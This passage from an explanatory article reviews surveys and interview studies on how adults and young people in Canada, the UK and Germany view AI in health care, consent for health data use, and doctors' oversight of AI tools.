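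The gap between 84% support for cancer AI and 40% comfort with AI tools for "future patients" is roughly what one would expect if a specific, valuable purpose makes people more supportive. But the surveys took place more than three years apart and used different panels. Lewis and colleagues asked people to agree or disagree with a statement of support, which tends to attract agreement, while King's College London asked about comfort and offered a neutral answer, which 22% chose. A person can also support research and still feel uneasy about taking part. The comparison therefore cannot show how large any such effect is.

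### Doctors, machines and human contact

The condition that doctors should make the decisions has much firmer support. In Lewis and colleagues' survey, 97% supported a pathologist diagnosing cancer with the help of AI, and only 24% supported a diagnosis by AI alone. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of 8,000 people in the UK, half of whom were told that staff would check the AI's decisions. Of these, 50% would be happy for AI to choose a medicine or treatment for them and 35% would not. Support was markedly lower among those told that no check was intended. Only the description of the checks differed, so this is good evidence that human oversight itself affects people's answers.

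Overall support for AI in treatment is harder to estimate. The Health Foundation found that 54% supported using AI for patient care, such as diagnosing illness and recommending treatment, and 33% did not. King's College London asked about AI that helps professionals with clinical decisions, and found 37% in favour and 38% against. Opposition differed by only five points, so much of the gap in support probably comes from the neutral option in the King's question, which 23% chose.

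The Ontario participants' other fears are also widespread. In the King's survey, 49% expected AI to worsen patients' personal relationships with health care providers over the next ten years. 59% expected it to reduce the number of health service managers, and 33% expected it to reduce the number of nurses. These are predictions, though, and some respondents may have welcomed fewer managers. When the Health Foundation made people choose, 55% put always getting health advice from a person ahead of getting it as quickly as possible.

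The Ontario discussions took place three years before ChatGPT, when few people had used anything like it. By May 2026, 46% of Canadians had turned to AI for health advice in the previous year, according to a poll reported in CP24's *Are Canadians turning to AI for medical advice* (2026). Canada Health Infoway (2026) found that the share of people comfortable with AI in their own care rose from 27% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Participants might talk less about robots and spying phones if the discussions were held now. But most people still want a doctor. In the CP24 poll, only 13% were comfortable with AI diagnosing them and prescribing medication without one, and 68% would rather wait two weeks to see a doctor than get an immediate diagnosis from AI.

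King's College London found that 92% of 25- to 34-year-olds and 88% of 18- to 24-year-olds had used an AI chatbot, compared with 46% of people aged 65 and over. Yet 18- to 24-year-olds were the age group most opposed to AI in clinical decisions, with 49% against it, compared with 36% of the oldest group. McCradden's focus groups included nobody under 25, so they could not have shown this opposition. The youngest adults were also less likely to want mandatory oversight, as only 21% said that a professional must always review an AI's decisions about their care, compared with 47% of people aged 65 and over.

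## Interviews and a survey with young people

McCradden's first two studies included nobody under 18, although much of her work was at a children's hospital. Between October 2021 and March 2022, a team she led at SickKids interviewed 28 current and former patients aged 10 to 17 about AI. Thai, Tsiandoulas and colleagues (2023) published the results in JAMA Network Open as *Perspectives of Youths on the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

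The team put up flyers in the hospital, advertised on social media and listed the study in the hospital's research database. Of the 44 people who got in touch, 15 were outside the age range and one stopped responding after agreeing to take part. Ontario does not require parental consent for research if a young person is capable of deciding, so participants consented for themselves.

The participants' average age was 15, and only six were under 13. Sixteen described themselves as female, ten as male and three as nonbinary, trans, two-spirit or gender diverse, while two preferred not to answer. These counts add up to 31, so some participants presumably chose more than one description. Fifteen were white or European, five were South Asian, and two each were Black, East Asian or mixed. The team also sought a range of medical experience. Ten participants had needed only urgent care, ten had chronic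 conditions, and seven had complex needs involving at least two care teams.

Kelly Thai conducted all the interviews online. Each lasted about an hour and began with a short explanation of AI and research, followed by three vignettes about fictional patients called River, Latisha and Chad. The team had tested the questions on two young people and a child life specialist, who helps children cope with hospital care. It had planned at least 12 interviews but did not aim for saturation, the point at which further interviews raise no new themes, so other young people might have raised further concerns.

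Kiley-Watkins's (2022) master's thesis in Adelaide, *Understanding Children and Youths' views of Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric Healthcare*, used the SickKids team's vignettes with six participants of the same ages. According to the thesis, the patients in the vignettes were in hospital with depression, lung problems and food poisoning.

### River: research on health data

All but one of the SickKids participants thought researchers should ask patients before using their data. A 12-year-old boy said that the information was about River, "so it's like River's choice". Everyone wanted to know the risks, the benefits and exactly what researchers would do with the data.

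Participants were willing to contribute data that might help future patients, even with no benefit to themselves. Some would share whatever the researchers considered relevant, while others would share only particular kinds of data. They saw clinical notes as a way for the care team to help River, and generally assumed that the team kept them private. Using the notes for research would change their purpose, so participants wanted researchers to ask first. One participant worried that a student could face stigma if a school obtained their health information.

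Participants were more protective of mental health data, which they considered more personal. Several also thought this data was less certain, because tests can't measure mental illness the way they can measure heart disease. The story may have encouraged this concern. Kiley-Watkins lists depression first among the three conditions, so River was probably the patient who had it.

Participants objected strongly to researchers using social media posts. They said people intend their posts for friends and family, and choose them to present a particular version of their lives. An 11-year-old pointed out that nobody has confirmed that a post "is actually true". Asking permission would address the privacy objection but would not make the posts more accurate. Participants were more willing to accept the use of data from watches and other health sensors, provided the wearer agreed. One 17-year-old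 said he would not mind researchers secretly using his posts and sensor data, "because it's not going to harm me".

### Latisha: a trial of an AI system

Latisha had to decide whether to join a trial of an AI system and was afraid to. Participants wanted the adults to find out why and answer her questions. If she and her parents disagreed, participants wanted to hear both sides, but agreed that nobody should override her reasonable wishes. They recognised that this might differ for a very young child. One 17-year-old added a scientific reason, that an unwilling participant would not give accurate answers.

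Most of the young people knew that a trial might not help the people in it. Yet many would have advised Latisha to join because they thought it would help her. Thai and colleagues see signs of therapeutic misconception, in which people mistake research for treatment designed to benefit them. Some of the remarks can be read more generously. A 13-year-old who would accept "any chance at getting better" when no other treatment was available may have understood the uncertainty.

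### Chad: a doctor who relies on AI

In Chad's story, a doctor made a recommendation from an AI system's output without seeing Chad, and the recommendation was wrong. Participants called the doctor "lazy", and one called the doctor's conduct "medical malpractice". Like the Ontario focus groups, they accepted AI as a tool under human control, but they were more specific about what control requires. They thought the doctor could look at the AI's output before or after visiting Chad, but had to see him before deciding. They expected an examination to reveal things the AI had missed, and a visit to show Chad he was a person and not a number.

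Most participants were more forgiving of a doctor's mistake than of an AI's, but they still held the doctor responsible when the AI was wrong, because using it responsibly was the doctor's job. The doctor in the story had plainly neglected the patient, which made this answer easy. Their answers don't show whom they would blame if a careful doctor had examined Chad and the AI had still misled them both. The Adelaide participants disagreed about blame, and one thought a doctor who had used the AI correctly was not at fault.

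### Why young people and adult patients differed on consent

Only about half of the participants at St. Michael's had said that each person must consent, and most accepted nonconsented use of deidentified data. Thai and colleagues conclude that young people put more emphasis on permission and adults on openness. They warn that young people may lose trust in AI even when researchers follow Canada's rules on nonconsented use. The gap between 27 of 28 young people and half of the adults is too wide to be due to chance, but the two studies differed in much more than age.

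Age may still matter, because adults make many decisions for children, who may especially value being asked. But adults often want to be asked too. *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging* (Agarwal, Salami and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 146 British parents, relatives and other carers, and 71% wanted to give permission before AI was used to interpret a child's scans. Respondents to the matching survey of children and young people, *How I would like AI used for my imaging*, also wanted to be asked. Both surveys concerned care rather than research, but fewer than half of the Canadians surveyed in 2023 were comfortable with deidentified data being used for research without consent. The difference may therefore be that the St. Michael's participants were unusually relaxed about consent, rather than that the young people were unusually strict.

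The questions also differed. The adults considered the records of an entire country, while the young people considered one hospital patient, River, whom a researcher could presumably ask directly. Thai and colleagues do not report asking what should happen if River were one of a million patients.

Deidentification was also more prominent in the adult interviews. Some young people might have relaxed their demand for consent if the interviewer had stressed deidentification as much. A 16-year-old in Toronto was willing to share data if "my name isn't going to be used anywhere", and an Adelaide participant would have given researchers everything, "as long as my name isn't attached to it". But this can explain only part of the difference between the two groups, because half of the adults did not insist on individual consent even as a general rule.

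Recruitment may also have widened the gap. Almost every patient invited at St. Michael's took part, whereas the young people had to volunteer. One of them answered a web posting, according to SickKids' *Youth voices should inform new future for the use of AI*. Teenagers who volunteer to spend an hour discussing the ethics of AI probably care more than most about having a say.

The difference between asking one patient and asking a whole country seems the most likely reason for much of the gap. Researchers could test this by giving both stories to both age groups.

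### A workshop and a larger survey

In March 2026, MediaSmarts (HabiloMédias in French), a Canadian non-profit centre for digital media literacy, published a report written with McCradden's laboratory. The French version is titled *Perspectives des jeunes sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle en soins de santé* (2026). The report draws on the same 28 interviews and adds a workshop with eight 10- to 14-year-olds and an online survey of more than 300 people aged 10 to 17.

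In the survey, 80% of respondents wanted control over who uses their data. This is a weaker demand than prior consent, since a right to opt out also gives people some control. Respondents were more comfortable with research that used deidentified data.

The workshop came closer to testing how firmly young people insist on permission. Participants compared a hospital that asked patients before using their data with others that did not, including one that offered to delete the data later. Some would accept use without prior consent if they could withdraw their data. Others replied that even after deletion, the hospital would still have used the data without permission. One participant acknowledged that asking was more work for the hospital but thought it more respectful. Participants also saw limits to deidentification, and one pointed out that a rare genetic disease could identify a patient's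 relatives too.

In the survey, 81% considered a hospital research team very trustworthy, but only 44% would trust a technology company working with a hospital. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents' average trust was 70.8 for medical research in general and 47.2 for research using AI. In a scenario where AI helped decide which emergency patients to treat first, 92.5% agreed that doctors or nurses should be able to overrule the AI.

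The survey also asked what to do with an AI tool if developers could not remove all its bias. Using it with a warning that it works less well for some patients scored 71.8 out of 100. Two stricter options, waiting until it worked equally well for everyone and using it only for patients it served very well, scored between 55 and 58. An average slightly above the midpoint does not show that most people agreed with these two options, although HabiloMédias describes the results as smaller majorities.

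The report cites the JAMA Network Open article for the study's design, but that article covers the interviews and not the survey. This leaves little basis for treating the 80% as an estimate for young Canadians in general.

The report also shows more disagreement about parents' role than the article did. Participants broadly agreed that preschool children are too young to decide alone. One interviewee said researchers should ask the parents of children up to about seven or eight, and another thought even a 16-year-old should listen to their parents. Others thought maturity mattered more than age, or said that a six-year-old has a right to privacy too.

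### What MediaSmarts recommends

The report makes four groups of recommendations, which go beyond what the young people said.

| Theme | Young people's views | MediaSmarts' advice to hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and consent | Patients should know when AI is involved and agree to each use of their data; views differ on the role of parents | Ask separately about different uses, ask again when a use changes, and let patients refuse AI or explain why they cannot |
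| Human involvement | AI should support clinicians, who remain responsible for care | Have clinicians review all AI-supported care, audit decisions and, where affordable, set up oversight committees that include young people |
| Transparency and trust | Staff should explain the purpose and risks of AI | Publish information about AI tools, keep records of their use and warn patients about known bias |
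| Privacy and data protection | Patients should control their data and know how hospitals protect them; some want a right to delete them | Collect only necessary data, allow deletion where possible and keep data on the hospital's own systems |

MediaSmarts also drew on its earlier research, existing guidelines and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The report does not attribute the audits or oversight committees to the young people. Their wish to hear about new uses of their data supports the advice to ask again, but this would be difficult in research on very large sets of records.

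MediaSmarts' guide for clinicians and hospital decision-makers, *What to Know, What to Ask, What to Say* (2026), simplifies the findings. It states that young people "strongly believe that age should not be a barrier to consent", although the interviewees disagreed on this. The guide is also more flexible than many participants were. It tells clinicians to say when they are using AI, but lets organisations decide whether their policy for a tool is to notify patients, seek consent or do neither, depending on the risk and patients' ability to choose.

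A sheet for families lists ten questions to ask about AI in health care. According to *Youth Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric Healthcare*, MediaSmarts' summary of the project, the sheet is meant to help patients understand their rights and discuss AI use, privacy and human oversight with their providers.

### Focus groups in Germany

A separate team found many of the same views in Germany. In 2024, Reinhart, Kerth and colleagues spoke to 58 people aged 8 to 17, recruited through a Düsseldorf hospital, two schools and private contacts (*Children and adolescents' views on artificial intelligence in pediatric healthcare*, 2026). Participants discussed two imagined apps, one to assess a child's development and one to monitor a chronic illness. Four of the 18 focus groups listed in the study's table had only one participant, so they were really individual interviews.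 Doctors led the sessions, which may have made participants less willing to criticise doctors.

The German participants wanted doctors to check AI's findings and make the final decisions. They feared misuse of their data, and adolescents largely rejected the use of social media data for the same reasons as in Toronto, privacy and unreliable posts. The adolescents generally became more receptive after moderators told them that such data might help detect depression or suicidal thoughts. Their objections depended partly on what they thought the data were for, so the SickKids participants might also have objected less if they had heard of a specific benefit.

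Reinhart and colleagues also report that young people wanted explicit consent, but for apps that would collect new data about their users. This does not show whether they would let researchers study existing hospital records without asking. They were as divided about parents' role as the Canadians were. Most rejected apps that only parents could use, yet most also preferred doctors to tell parents about an AI's findings before telling the child. They did not agree on when someone is old enough to consent to AI in their care, and each age group considered its own age appropriate.
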